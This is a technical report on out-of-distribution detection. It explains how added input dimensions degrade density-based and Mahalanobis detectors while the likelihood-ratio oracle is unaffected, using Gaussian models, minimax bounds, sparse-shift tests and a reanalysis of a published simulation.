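# How dimension affects the separability of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data

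## In-distribution data, out-of-distribution data and dimension

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Data from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs that receives a photograph of an airplane. The classifier can only label it a cat or a dog, and may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Deployed models regularly receive OOD inputs, for example when a hospital changes its scanners or a car drives through a city where nobody collected training data. A detector that flags these inputs lets the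 system abstain or pass the case to a person before anyone acts on a meaningless label.

Whether an input is ID or OOD depends on where it came from, not on how strange it looks. The airplane is a semantic shift because it belongs to a class the model never learned. A cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift because the label "cat" still applies but the appearance has changed. A photograph of a cat from the same source as the training photographs is ID, however odd or rare it is. Conversely, an OOD input can land in the middle of the ID data.

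The detector receives every input as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input's dimension. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has dimension 3,072. The question is whether ID and OOD data become harder to tell apart as dimension increases, and if so, why.

### Scores, thresholds and detectors

Most detectors consist of a scoring function, which turns an input into a single number, and a threshold on that number. In this report, a higher score means the input is more OOD-like; many papers use the opposite sign.

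The most obvious score uses the ID probability density p(x) and flags a point as OOD when p(x) is low. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, set the cut-off so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, and call the result the "ideal classifier". But the rule uses no information about the OOD data, and it is the best possible rule only under special conditions, such as when OOD points are spread evenly over the whole space.

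If the ID data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the density depends on x only through the Mahalanobis distance,

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance M(x) is the distance from the mean after rescaling each direction by the spread of the data in that direction. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A point 10 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the first axis and 10 if it lies along the second. For a single Gaussian, the density falls as M(x) rises, so ranking points by increasing M(x) is the same as ranking them by decreasing density. With several classes, the score is usually the distance to the nearest class mean.

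A one-class detector uses only ID data. Examples include Mahalanobis distance with an estimated mean and covariance, and the distance from a test point to its k-th closest training point. Most practical detectors are one-class because, as Morteza and Li point out, nobody knows in advance what the OOD data will be, so one can't train an ordinary two-class classifier on them. Collecting some OOD examples only partly solves this problem. Li and colleagues took the features of an image classifier and kept the 32 combinations of them that best distinguished one OOD dataset from the ID data. This improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of two others.

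The oracle detector, by contrast, has access to both densities and thresholds their likelihood ratio, p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at any given false-alarm rate. A detector that may wrongly flag 5% of ID data catches the most OOD data by flagging the regions where the likelihood ratio is highest, because these contain the most OOD probability per unit of ID probability. Nobody can build the oracle outside a simulation, but it serves as a benchmark for the detectors that people can build.

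### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose 20 ID test points have the scores 1, 2, …, 20, and five OOD points have the scores 10.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a random OOD point scores higher than a random ID point. The example has 100 such pairs. The OOD point at 10.5 outscores ten ID points, the one at 18.5 outscores eighteen, and the remaining three outscore all twenty. The OOD point therefore scores higher in 88 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank ID points above OOD points.

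FPR95 is the fraction of OOD points accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID points. In this case, that threshold accepts the nineteen ID points with scores up to 19 and two of the five OOD points, so FPR95 is 40% despite a respectable AUROC of 0.88.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. Morteza and Li list results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than the energy score, which is computed from the network's class outputs (93.24% against 91.88%). But the energy score has a lower, and therefore better, FPR95 (33.01% against 36.96%).

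FPR95 here treats ID as the positive class, as in Morteza and Li. Some works treat OOD as the positive class instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of clean inputs flagged. In the small example, that threshold catches all five OOD points but also flags ten of the twenty ID points, or 50%. Figures from the two conventions are not comparable, even though they often have the same name.

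### Overlap is one thing, a detector's performance another

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all regions of the space, between the probability that an OOD point falls in a region and the probability that an ID point does. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

If the region is the set of points that a detector flags as OOD, the difference is the share of OOD points it catches minus the share of ID points it flags by mistake. For any detector, this difference is at most the total variation distance. The oracle reaches this maximum by flagging every point where the OOD density is higher than the ID density. If the distance is 0.8, the best possible detector still misclassifies 10% of an even mixture of ID and OOD data.

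The two distributions set that ceiling, and detectors differ in how close they get to it. For example, suppose a machine's temperature and vibration readings are independent Gaussians, each measured in units of its own standard deviation. A fault raises the average vibration by three standard deviations and leaves the temperature unchanged. The total variation distance between healthy and faulty readings is 0.87, and the oracle has an AUROC of 0.98. On the same data, a detector that scores only the temperature has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the squared deviations of both readings, reaches 0.95.

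The statement that ID and OOD data "become less separable" can mean that the distributions overlap more, or that a particular detector picks up less of the difference between them. Only new measurements can help with overlap, while a better score on the same measurements may be enough to fix a poor detector.

Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances on the internal features of four image classifiers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k. For each OOD dataset, they then kept only the few dozen or few hundred principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that gave the best AUROC. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Discarding coordinates can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions, so the gain came from the detector making better use of information that was already in the full features.

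In-distribution and out-of-distribution data can also overlap. The same researchers trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, and the dogs largely overlapped the cats in a plot of the features. People can easily tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, so the pixels must contain the difference. The network could discard this difference because it wasn't needed to distinguish the three training classes. Any claim about overlap therefore has to specify the space.

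Li and colleagues also estimate how much error is unavoidable. They train a linear classifier, which they call the "Oracle", on both ID and OOD features, and treat its remaining error as error that no feature-based method could remove. That seems too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate the features with a flat boundary, and the likelihood ratio may need a curved one. Their "Oracle" therefore gives only a lower bound on the performance of the oracle detector defined above, which is the best possible.

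### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension, d, is the number of coordinates in which each data point is recorded. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. The second can be far below the first. Photographs of a single dial, from a fixed camera in constant light, may have a million pixels each, but the only thing that changes is the angle of the needle. Their ambient dimension is a million and their intrinsic dimension is one. (The pictures trace a curve through pixel space, so "directions" here means directions of movement from a given picture.)

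Much high-dimensional data behaves somewhat like low-dimensional data because it comes from sampling a continuous object finely. Donoho (2000), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*, gives the example of the Brownian bridge, a random curve pinned to zero at both ends. Recording the curve at 1,000 points instead of 100 multiplies the ambient dimension by ten, but the principal components approach sampled sine waves. The k-th component's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k², so the first five carry about 89% of it however fine the sampling. The curve strictly varies in infinitely many directions, but for most purposes it behaves like a low-dimensional object, and the number of coordinates is a poor guide to how hard it is to model.

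### The standard Gaussian in d dimensions

The standard Gaussian in d dimensions is at the other extreme, because it varies equally in every coordinate. Its coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and its intrinsic and ambient dimensions are both d. Most of the theory about dimension and detection starts from this distribution.

The squared length of a sample is the sum of d squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d (it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom). The length is therefore about √d, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 and hardly changes with dimension. About 95% of samples have a length between 8.6 and 11.4 when d = 100, and between 98.6 and 101.4 when d = 10,000, so the shell becomes very thin relative to its radius as d grows.

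Samples from a high-dimensional standard Gaussian rarely land near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. The density falls with distance r from the origin as e^(−r²/2), but the volume at that distance grows as r^(d−1), and the product of the two peaks at r = √(d−1). In *The Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of university lecture notes, Ellis (2024) calculates how many samples fall where the density is at least half its maximum. About 76% do in one dimension, and 50% in two. The same calculation for ten dimensions gives less than 0.1%. The region that holds almost all the probability is called the typical set, and for a high-dimensional Gaussian it excludes the point of highest density.

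### What "curse of dimensionality" means

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s; Ellis traces it to the preface of a 1956 technical report. Bellman was concerned with computing time, not with samples, noise or detection. As Donoho recounts the argument, finding the minimum of a function by checking every point on a grid with ten steps per variable takes 10¹⁰ evaluations for ten variables and 10²⁰ for twenty. Bellman concluded that exhaustive search was hopeless and recommended dynamic programming, his method of breaking a long chain of decisions into a sequence of smaller problems.

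The phrase has since spread to a number of other effects. Four of them matter for detection:

- Volume moves to the edges. In a ten-dimensional cube, an inner cube with edges 93% as long contains only half the volume, and in a hundred dimensions the inner edges must be 99.3% as long. The Gaussian shell is a relative of this effect.
- Distances between random points become nearly equal in relative terms, which is known as distance concentration.
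- The number of samples needed to estimate a general function or density to a given accuracy grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.
- Irrelevant coordinates, those in which ID and OOD data do not differ, add noise to any score that weighs them along with the rest. The temperature reading of the faulty machine was one.

These effects can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A larger training set reduces estimation error but does not remove the effect of an irrelevant coordinate, because even a Mahalanobis distance computed from the exact mean and covariance includes that coordinate. Writers also disagree about which effects are harmful. Donoho counts the concentration of Gaussian lengths around √d among the "blessings" of dimensionality, since it makes random fluctuations predictable. Morteza and Li note that the same Gaussian has expected squared length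 d, and cite this as part of the curse of dimensionality and the reason OOD detection deteriorates in high dimension.

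## What added dimensions do to a shift of fixed size

A detector can get worse as dimensions are added even when the ID and OOD distributions stay the same distance apart. Two Gaussians that differ only in their means show this. Let the ID data follow the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, N(0, I), and let the OOD data follow N(m, I). The shift, r, is the length of m in units of the ID standard deviation. The detector receives one input at a time and uses the exact ID distribution, so none of the losses below come from errors in estimated parameters.

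Assuming an identity covariance matrix is not very restrictive. If ID and OOD data share some other covariance matrix, rescaling and rotating the data can turn that matrix into the identity, and r is then the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. The assumption that ID and OOD data share a covariance matrix matters more, because OOD data with a smaller spread than the ID data can behave very differently.

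### The oracle loses nothing

The likelihood ratio at a point x is

p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) = exp(m·x − r²/2).

The oracle therefore needs only the dot product m·x, or equivalently t = m·x/r, the position of x along the line from the ID mean to the OOD mean. For ID data, t follows N(0, 1). For OOD data it follows N(r, 1). The difference between an OOD value of t and an ID value is normal with mean r and variance 2, so the OOD value is higher with probability

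AUROC (oracle) = Φ(r/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The dimension d does not appear in this formula. A shift of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a shift of 3 gives 0.98, and with a shift of 10 the oracle ranks fewer than one pair in a trillion wrongly, whether the data have one coordinate or a million. The total variation distance, 2Φ(r/2) − 1, does not depend on d either.

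For any two distributions, Gaussian or not, adding coordinates cannot increase the overlap. Any region defined by ten coordinates can still be defined after an eleventh is added, by leaving the eleventh unrestricted. The total variation distance is then a maximum over a larger collection of regions, so it can't fall. Similarly, any detector that works on ten coordinates can be applied to eleven by ignoring the last one, so the oracle's AUROC can't fall either.

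The overlap stays the same only if the new coordinate, given the old ones, has the same distribution in both kinds of data. Otherwise it shrinks, and this can happen even when the new coordinate looks useless by itself. Suppose a fault raises one sensor's average reading by one standard deviation, which gives an oracle AUROC of 0.76. A second sensor does not respond to the fault, but its readings correlate at 0.9 with the first sensor's because both follow room temperature. The oracle can use the second reading to subtract most of the shared fluctuation. This increases the shift, measured as a Mahalanobis distance, from 1 to 1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 2.29, and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95.

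### The density score collects noise from every coordinate

When ID data follow N(0, I), the density score ranks points by their squared length, which has mean d and variance 2d for ID data. Each coordinate of an OOD point is mᵢ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is standard normal noise, so the squared coordinate is zᵢ² + 2mᵢzᵢ + mᵢ². The sum over all coordinates has mean d + r² and variance 2d + 4r².

The two means differ by r², however many coordinates there are. But the difference between the squared lengths of a random OOD point and a random ID point has variance 4d + 4r², because every coordinate contributes noise whether or not it contributes to the shift. Treating this difference as normal, which is reasonable for a sum of many independent terms, gives

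AUROC (density score) ≈ Φ( r² / (2√(d + r²)) ).

The signal r² stays fixed while the noise grows as √d. The same approximation gives FPR95. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID data is d + 1.645√(2d), and the share of OOD data below it is Φ((1.645√(2d) − r²)/√(2d + 4r²)). For a shift of 10:

| Dimension d | ID squared length (mean ± s.d.) | OOD squared length (mean ± s.d.) | Density score AUROC | Density score FPR95 | Oracle AUROC |
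|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 200 ± 24 | 0.9998 | 0.1% | ≈ 1 |
| 512 | 512 ± 32 | 612 ± 38 | 0.98 | 10% | ≈ 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,100 ± 49 | 0.93 | 29% | ≈ 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 141 | 10,100 ± 143 | 0.69 | 82% | ≈ 1 |

The density-score columns are normal approximations. Using the exact chi-squared distributions changes the AUROCs by less than 0.001 and FPR95 by little more than a percentage point; at d = 1,000, for example, FPR95 is closer to 31% than 29%. FPR95 deteriorates much earlier than AUROC. At 1,000 dimensions the detector accepts almost a third of the OOD data, even though its AUROC is still a respectable 0.93. Morteza and Li found a similar decline in a simulation with a distance of 10 and several ID classes.

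High-dimensional Gaussian data lie in thin shells. At d = 10,000, ID points have a length of about 100 and OOD points about 100.5. Both vary by about 0.7, so the two ranges of length largely overlap. The shells' centres are 10 units apart, but a score based only on distance from the origin does not measure this separation.

An exact expression for the AUROC shows more precisely what goes wrong. The density score ranks an OOD point x above an ID point y when |x|² − |y|² = (x − y)·(x + y) is positive, which happens when x − y has a positive component in the direction of x + y. The vectors x − y and x + y are independent, and both have mean m and variance 2 in each coordinate. If θ is the angle between x + y and m, then given θ, the component is normal with mean r cos θ and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(r cos θ/√2). The AUROC is the average of this probability over the distribution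 of θ.

The oracle takes the component of x − y in the direction of m, so cos θ = 1. The density score effectively uses x + y in place of m. In high dimension, x + y is mostly noise and nearly perpendicular to m. At d = 10,000 and r = 10, cos θ is typically 0.07, so the density score separates the data at a shift of 10 about as well as the oracle does at a shift of 0.7.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) states that, for Gaussian data with a shared covariance matrix, the AUROC of a one-class Mahalanobis detector depends on the size of the shift m but not on its direction. A shift of 10 in one coordinate therefore gives the same AUROC as a shift of 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates.

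The machine with a vibration fault is a milder case. With two sensors, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.95. If the engineers add 98 sensors unrelated to the fault, its AUROC falls to about 0.67, while the oracle's stays at 0.98.

### How fast the shift has to grow

So far r has stayed fixed while d increased. If ID and OOD data also differ in the new coordinates, r grows with d, and the formula for the density score shows how much growth is enough.

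If r = c·d^(1/4), the signal r² = c²√d grows as fast as the noise, and the AUROC tends to Φ(c²/2). If r grows more slowly than d^(1/4), the AUROC tends to 0.5, and if it grows faster, the AUROC tends to 1. A constant shift δ in every coordinate gives r = δ√d, so r² grows in proportion to d, faster than the noise, and the AUROC tends to 1.

The next table starts from a shift of 5 in 100 dimensions and gives the AUROC of the density score in each case, again using the normal approximation.

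| Dimension d | r stays at 5 | r grows as d^(1/4) | Shift of 0.5 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 (r = 5) | 0.87 (r = 5) | 0.87 (r = 5) |
| 10,000 | 0.55 (r = 5) | 0.89 (r = 15.8) | ≈ 1 (r = 50) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.505 (r = 5) | 0.89 (r = 50) | ≈ 1 (r = 500) |

Which column applies depends on what the new coordinates measure. If a fault disturbs every part of a machine, each new sensor picks up some of it and makes detection easier. If the fault is confined to one bearing, sensors elsewhere leave r unchanged and add noise to the score. This partly explains why Donoho disagrees with Morteza and Li about whether the concentration of Gaussian lengths is a blessing. As d grows, a change proportional to d far exceeds a variation of √(2d), while a fixed change eventually becomes too small to detect against it.

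The shift that the density score needs grows slowly with dimension, but the growth is not negligible. To reach an AUROC of 0.95, the score needs a shift of 6.2 at d = 100, 18.3 at d = 10,000 and 57 at d = 1,000,000. The oracle reaches 0.95 with a shift of 2.33 at all three dimensions.

### No detector does better in every direction

Could a better one-class detector than the density score avoid this loss? Statisticians studied this question long before anyone used the term "out-of-distribution detection". In their version, someone observes a single vector of Gaussian noise, possibly with an unknown signal added, and has to decide whether the signal is zero. This is the same as deciding whether one input comes from N(0, I) or from N(m, I) with m unknown.

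The standard approach, called minimax, is to judge each test by its worst case. *Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen, 2022) defines the risk of a test as its false-alarm probability plus its highest probability of missing a signal of at least a given length. Random guessing has a risk of 1. The minimax separation radius is the shortest length at which some test keeps the risk below a chosen tolerance. Yuri Ingster did much of the early work in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly for limits in which the noise goes to zero.

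Baraud (2000), in *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection*, gave a bound that holds at every dimension. Take any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α. For noise of variance 1, there is always a shift with

r² = √(2 ln(1 + η²) · d), where η = 2(1 − α − β),

that the test misses with probability at least β. If α and β are both 5%, this works out at r = 1.30·d^(1/4). At d = 10,000, then, no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch 95% of OOD inputs for every shift of length 13. The squared-length test manages it at a length of about 21.8, by the normal approximation, and the oracle needs only 3.3. As Baraud points out, the squared-length test attains the order d^(1/4), so other tests can improve on it by a constant factor at most.

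The density score has the best possible worst-case performance over directions of m, including the constant factor. Suppose the direction of m is uniformly random. The likelihood ratio averaged over directions depends only on the length of x and increases with it, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score with the same false-alarm rate catches more OOD data on average. Since the density score does equally well in every direction, any score that does better in some directions must do worse in others.

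The exponent 1/4 arises because random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular. Two independent random shifts of length r have a dot product of typical size r²/√d. If every coordinate of m is r/√d with a random sign, the average OOD density differs from the ID density, in the chi-squared sense (the mean squared relative difference), by at most exp(r⁴/(2d)) − 1. This bound is close to zero when r is much smaller than d^(1/4). Setting the bound equal to η² gives Baraud's formula.

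Whether this calculation shows real overlap or only a weak detector depends on how the OOD inputs are shifted. If they all share one fixed shift m, the overlap is tiny and the detector fails to use information that separates the distributions. But if each OOD input is shifted in its own random direction, the OOD distribution is the average over directions, which overlaps more with the ID distribution as d grows, and the density score is the oracle. This is consistent with the rule that added coordinates can't increase overlap, because the comparison also changes the old coordinates. A random shift of length 10 in 10,000 dimensions has a length of only about 1 in any given hundred of them.

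The bound also applies only to decisions about single inputs. If a camera fault shifts every photograph in the same way, a detector can average several of them, which reduces the noise and leaves the shift intact. Averaging n inputs has the same effect as multiplying r by √n. With r = 10 and d = 10,000, averaging four inputs raises the AUROC of the density score from 0.69 to about 0.975.

### Shifts in a few coordinates

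The worst case covers every direction equally, but some shifts may be more plausible than others. For example, a broken sensor changes only one reading. A natural score for such a shift is the largest absolute value among the coordinates.

At d = 1,000, the largest absolute value stays below 4.05 in 95% of ID inputs, so a test can use 4.05 as its threshold. If an OOD input is shifted by 10 in one coordinate, that coordinate falls below the threshold about once in a billion times. On the same data, the density score misses 29% of OOD inputs. At a million dimensions, the threshold rises only to 5.45, because the largest of d noise values grows roughly as √(2 ln d), and the test misses only about three OOD inputs in a million.

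The largest-coordinate score does badly when the shift is spread across many coordinates. If the same shift of 10 is divided equally among the 1,000 coordinates, each moves by 0.32 and the test accepts about 90% of OOD inputs, compared with 29% for the density score.

One can hedge by running both tests and flagging an input if either test flags it. Baraud combines tests this way, splitting the permitted false alarms between a test on the overall squared length and tests on small sets of coordinates. In the example, giving each test a 2.5% false-alarm rate keeps detection of the single-coordinate shift almost perfect, but the share of inputs accepted under the spread-out shift rises from 29% to about 40%.

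Balachandran's result does not cover the largest-coordinate score. The proof is worded as though no score built from the ID distribution alone could have an AUROC that depends on the orientation of the shift. That is true of the Mahalanobis distance and other scores that treat all directions alike, but the largest-coordinate score is also built from the ID distribution alone, and its AUROC depends heavily on orientation. It detects shifts along the axes better, at the expense of other shifts. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the axes mean anything, as they do for a list of sensor readings. Rotating the data first turns a shift in one sensor into small shifts in many coordinates, which removes the advantage.

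Between one affected coordinate and all of them there is a range of cases. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study shifts that raise a small fraction of the coordinates by the same amount, where the amount is too small for the affected coordinates to stand out above the largest noise values. They find that, as d goes to infinity:

- With fewer than about d^(1/4) affected coordinates (10 out of 10,000), the largest-coordinate test works whenever any test does.
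- With between d^(1/4) and √d affected (10 to 100 out of 10,000), it can fail where a better test succeeds.
- In both ranges, Fisher's method fails. It is a classical test that adds up evidence from all the coordinates, much as the squared length does.

The better test is called higher criticism, after a remark by the statistician John Tukey about a psychologist who found 11 of 250 tests significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels. It converts each coordinate to a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a value at least as high. At each level, it compares the fraction of p-values below that level with the fraction expected by chance and divides the excess by its standard deviation. It then takes the largest result across levels. Unlike the likelihood ratio test, it can be used without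 knowing in advance how many coordinates the shift affects or by how much.

The excess is often easiest to detect at values well above the size of the shift. In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin raise 1,000 coordinates out of a million by 2.04. Noise puts about 20,700 coordinates above 2.04, where the affected ones are centred, with a standard deviation of 142. The shift adds about 480, an excess of 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.08, twice as far out, noise puts only about 22.5 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and the affected group contributes about 21. The excess there is larger, at 4.4 standard deviations, because noise thins out much faster than the affected group.

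The squared length works in this simulation, where the total shift is 64 and the density score would have an AUROC of about 0.98. Exactly √d coordinates are affected, which puts the example at the edge of the range where higher criticism has a theoretical advantage. That advantage can also require an enormous number of dimensions to appear. For a weaker shift with ten billion coordinates, Donoho and Jin calculate an expected excess of only 2.29 standard deviations, while the maximum over all levels typically reaches about 2.50 from noise alone. The theory also assumes independent coordinates that each give a p-value. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, a 2021 follow-up, reports that higher criticism is optimal for many other kinds of sparse shift, but that it is unclear whether it can be adapted to observations that are themselves vectors.

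For detectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, a result that holds at finite d is more useful. Collier, Comminges and Tsybakov (2015), in *Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes*, find the size of shift that a test needs if at most s coordinates are affected and nobody knows which ones. Up to a constant factor, the squared length has to be

- s·ln(1 + d/s²) if s is below √d, and
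- √d if s is √d or more.

When s is below √d, their test discards every coordinate with an absolute value below √(2 ln(1 + d/s²)), which removes most of the noise. It then squares each remaining coordinate, subtracts the average that noise alone would give, and adds up the results. When s is √d or more, the test uses the full squared length. Once the shift affects more than about √d coordinates, knowing that it is sparse therefore no longer reduces the order of magnitude of the shift required.

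### The price of not knowing where to look

These results show how much each piece of information about the shift reduces the size of shift needed for reliable detection. The table gives that size squared, leaving out constant factors, with an example in which the shift affects 10 of 10,000 coordinates.

| What the detector knows about the shift | Order of r² needed | Example: d = 10,000, s = 10 |
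|---|---|---|
| Its direction | 1 | 1 |
| Which s coordinates it affects | √s | 3 |
| That it affects at most s coordinates, with s below √d | s·ln(1 + d/s²) | 46 |
| Nothing | √d | 100 |

Dimension has no effect on a detector given the direction of the shift, just as it has none on the oracle. A detector given only the coordinates to check faces a problem in s dimensions instead of d, because it can ignore the rest. Most of the added difficulty in this example comes from not knowing which coordinates to check. Baraud remarks on the same gap, noting that when the locations of the non-zero coordinates are unknown, the squared shift has to grow at least in proportion to their number, instead of its square root, as long as they are few enough.

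The loss in the two-Gaussian model therefore comes from not knowing the direction of the shift. The ID and OOD distributions are equally far apart in all four rows, and the detector in each row already uses the exact ID distribution, so more ID data cannot move a detector from one row to another. Moving it requires information or an assumption about the shift, such as a few OOD examples or a reason to expect that faults affect one sensor at a time.

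## A simulated benchmark with the density known

With real data, researchers can rarely change the dimension without changing something else. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs with 3,072 values each, and its distance from any given OOD dataset is fixed. Shrinking the images lowers the dimension but also changes their content. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) shrank images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, with photographs of house numbers as ID data and celebrity faces as OOD data. AUROC rose from 0.985 to 0.998, which their theory of dimension did not predict. They attributed the rise to resizing, which strengthens the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

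Changing the number of features in a trained network doesn't isolate the effect of dimension either, because each dimension requires training or fitting a new model. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the SSD+ detector began to collapse at 512 feature dimensions with CIFAR-10 as ID data, while the paper's proposed method lost very little. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a model with a full covariance matrix for each class stopped improving at 128 dimensions, while models that ignore correlations between features did considerably better. In both cases, the trend depends on the detector at least as much as on the dimension.

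A simulation avoids these problems because the researcher can set the dimension, the shift and the number of classes separately. The detector can also use the exact density, so errors from training a model don't affect the results.

### Morteza and Li's simulation

Morteza and Li built such a simulation to test a score that they call GEM, for "Gaussian mixture based energy measurement". For k classes, it is

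GEM(x) = log Σⱼ exp(−½ Mⱼ(x)²),

where Mⱼ(x) is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean of class j. If the classes are equally common Gaussians that share a covariance matrix, GEM equals the logarithm of the ID density plus a constant. It is therefore the density score for several classes, except that a high GEM means ID.

The nearest class dominates the sum. GEM exceeds the nearest class's term, −½M², by at most log k, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. Ranking points by GEM is therefore almost the same as ranking them by distance to the nearest class mean. On the features of trained networks, both scores had an FPR95 of about 37% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and about 57% with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The two scores differed by at most 0.25 percentage points.

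In the simulation, every class has identity covariance and a mean at distance r from the origin. Each mean has equal non-zero values in its own block of coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so the means are orthogonal and √2·r apart. The OOD data follow the standard Gaussian centered at the origin, so their mean is equally far from every class mean. Morteza and Li use 10 and 100 classes, to imitate CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and draw 20,000 ID samples. Each curve averages five runs. GEM uses the true means and covariance, so the number of samples affects only the precision of the measured FPR95.

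They vary one setting at a time:

- When d goes from 100 to 1,000 at a fixed distance of r = 10, FPR95 rises. It is higher with 100 classes than with 10.
- When r grows, FPR95 falls, and the difference between 10 and 100 classes disappears at very large distances.
- When the number of classes goes from 10 to 100 at d = 512 and r = 10, FPR95 rises.

Morteza and Li conclude that higher dimensions "can be a key factor inducing the detrimental effect in OOD detection". This holds for their score, but the simulation has no oracle, so it cannot show whether ID and OOD data overlap more in higher dimensions.

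### Working out the false positives

One can calculate the results without running the simulation. The squared distance from an ID point to its own class mean has expected value d and variance 2d. At r = 10, the other class means are about 14 units away and almost never affect the results.

For an OOD point z, the squared distance to the mean of class j is

|z|² + r² − 2r·tⱼ,

where tⱼ is the component of z in the direction of that mean. For any particular class, this averages d + 100 when r = 10, which is 100 more than for an ID point and its own class. But the score goes by the nearest class, the one with the largest tⱼ. The components t₁, …, tₖ are independent standard normal variables. The largest of ten averages 1.54, and the largest of a hundred averages 2.51. The excess of 100 therefore shrinks to about 100 − 20 × 1.54 = 69 with ten classes and to 50 with a hundred.

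This excess does not depend on d, while the noise in the squared distances grows as √d, as in the two-Gaussian model. Let T be the largest tⱼ. The variance of the OOD squared distance is 2d + 4r²·Var(T) − 4r·E(T), where the last term appears because points with a large T tend to be farther from the origin. For r = 10, the variance is 2d + 76 with ten classes and 2d − 26 with a hundred. If we treat the squared distances as normal, we get the following table, also for r = 10.

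| Dimension d | FPR95, 1 class | FPR95, 10 classes | FPR95, 100 classes | FPR95 of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | ≈ 0 |
| 200 | 0.9% | 5% | 19% | ≈ 0 |
| 512 | 10% | 31% | 54% | ≈ 0 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 54% | 70% | ≈ 0 |

The normal approximation should be within about three percentage points of the exact values. In both the approximation and the published curves, FPR95 rises with dimension and is higher for 100 classes than for 10. AUROC again looks less alarming. At d = 1,000 it is still 0.86 with 10 classes and 0.79 with 100.

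The oracle column follows from the likelihood ratio, which in this simulation is

p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) = k / Σⱼ exp(r·tⱼ − r²/2).

The ratio depends on x only through its k components along the class means. Those components have the same distributions whether the data have 100 coordinates or 1,000, so adding dimensions in this benchmark creates no extra overlap and does not affect the oracle's performance. In effect, the oracle checks whether any component is close to 10, which is true of nearly every ID point. Even with 100 classes, it misranks fewer than one pair in ten billion. At d = 1,000, the rule that Morteza and Li call the "ideal classifier" accepts more than half of the OOD data, although the two distributions are almost perfectly separable.

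A detector can do much better here without any OOD examples. The class means are known from ID data, so it can project every input onto the directions that separate them and apply the density score there. At d = 1,000, this reduces FPR95 from 54% to practically zero with ten classes, and from 70% to about 2% with a hundred. However, the projection discards any shift perpendicular to those directions. It works in this benchmark because the OOD data lie between the classes, and a detector for real OOD data would need some reason to expect the same.

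### The effect of the number of classes

Each additional class makes an OOD point more likely to fall near a class mean. This effect grows slowly, because the largest of k standard normal variables grows roughly as √(2 ln k). At d = 512 and r = 10, FPR95 rises from 31% with 10 classes to 38% with 20, 47% with 50 and 54% with 100.

Distance also matters, because r² grows faster than the discount 2r·T. At r = 15, FPR95 is below 0.2% for both 10 and 100 classes, which explains why the published curves meet at large distances. At r = 5, the discount for 100 classes is about 25, which cancels r². An OOD point is then on average as close to its nearest class mean as an ID point is to its own, and the density score accepts about 95% of OOD data regardless of dimension, while the oracle accepts about 4%.

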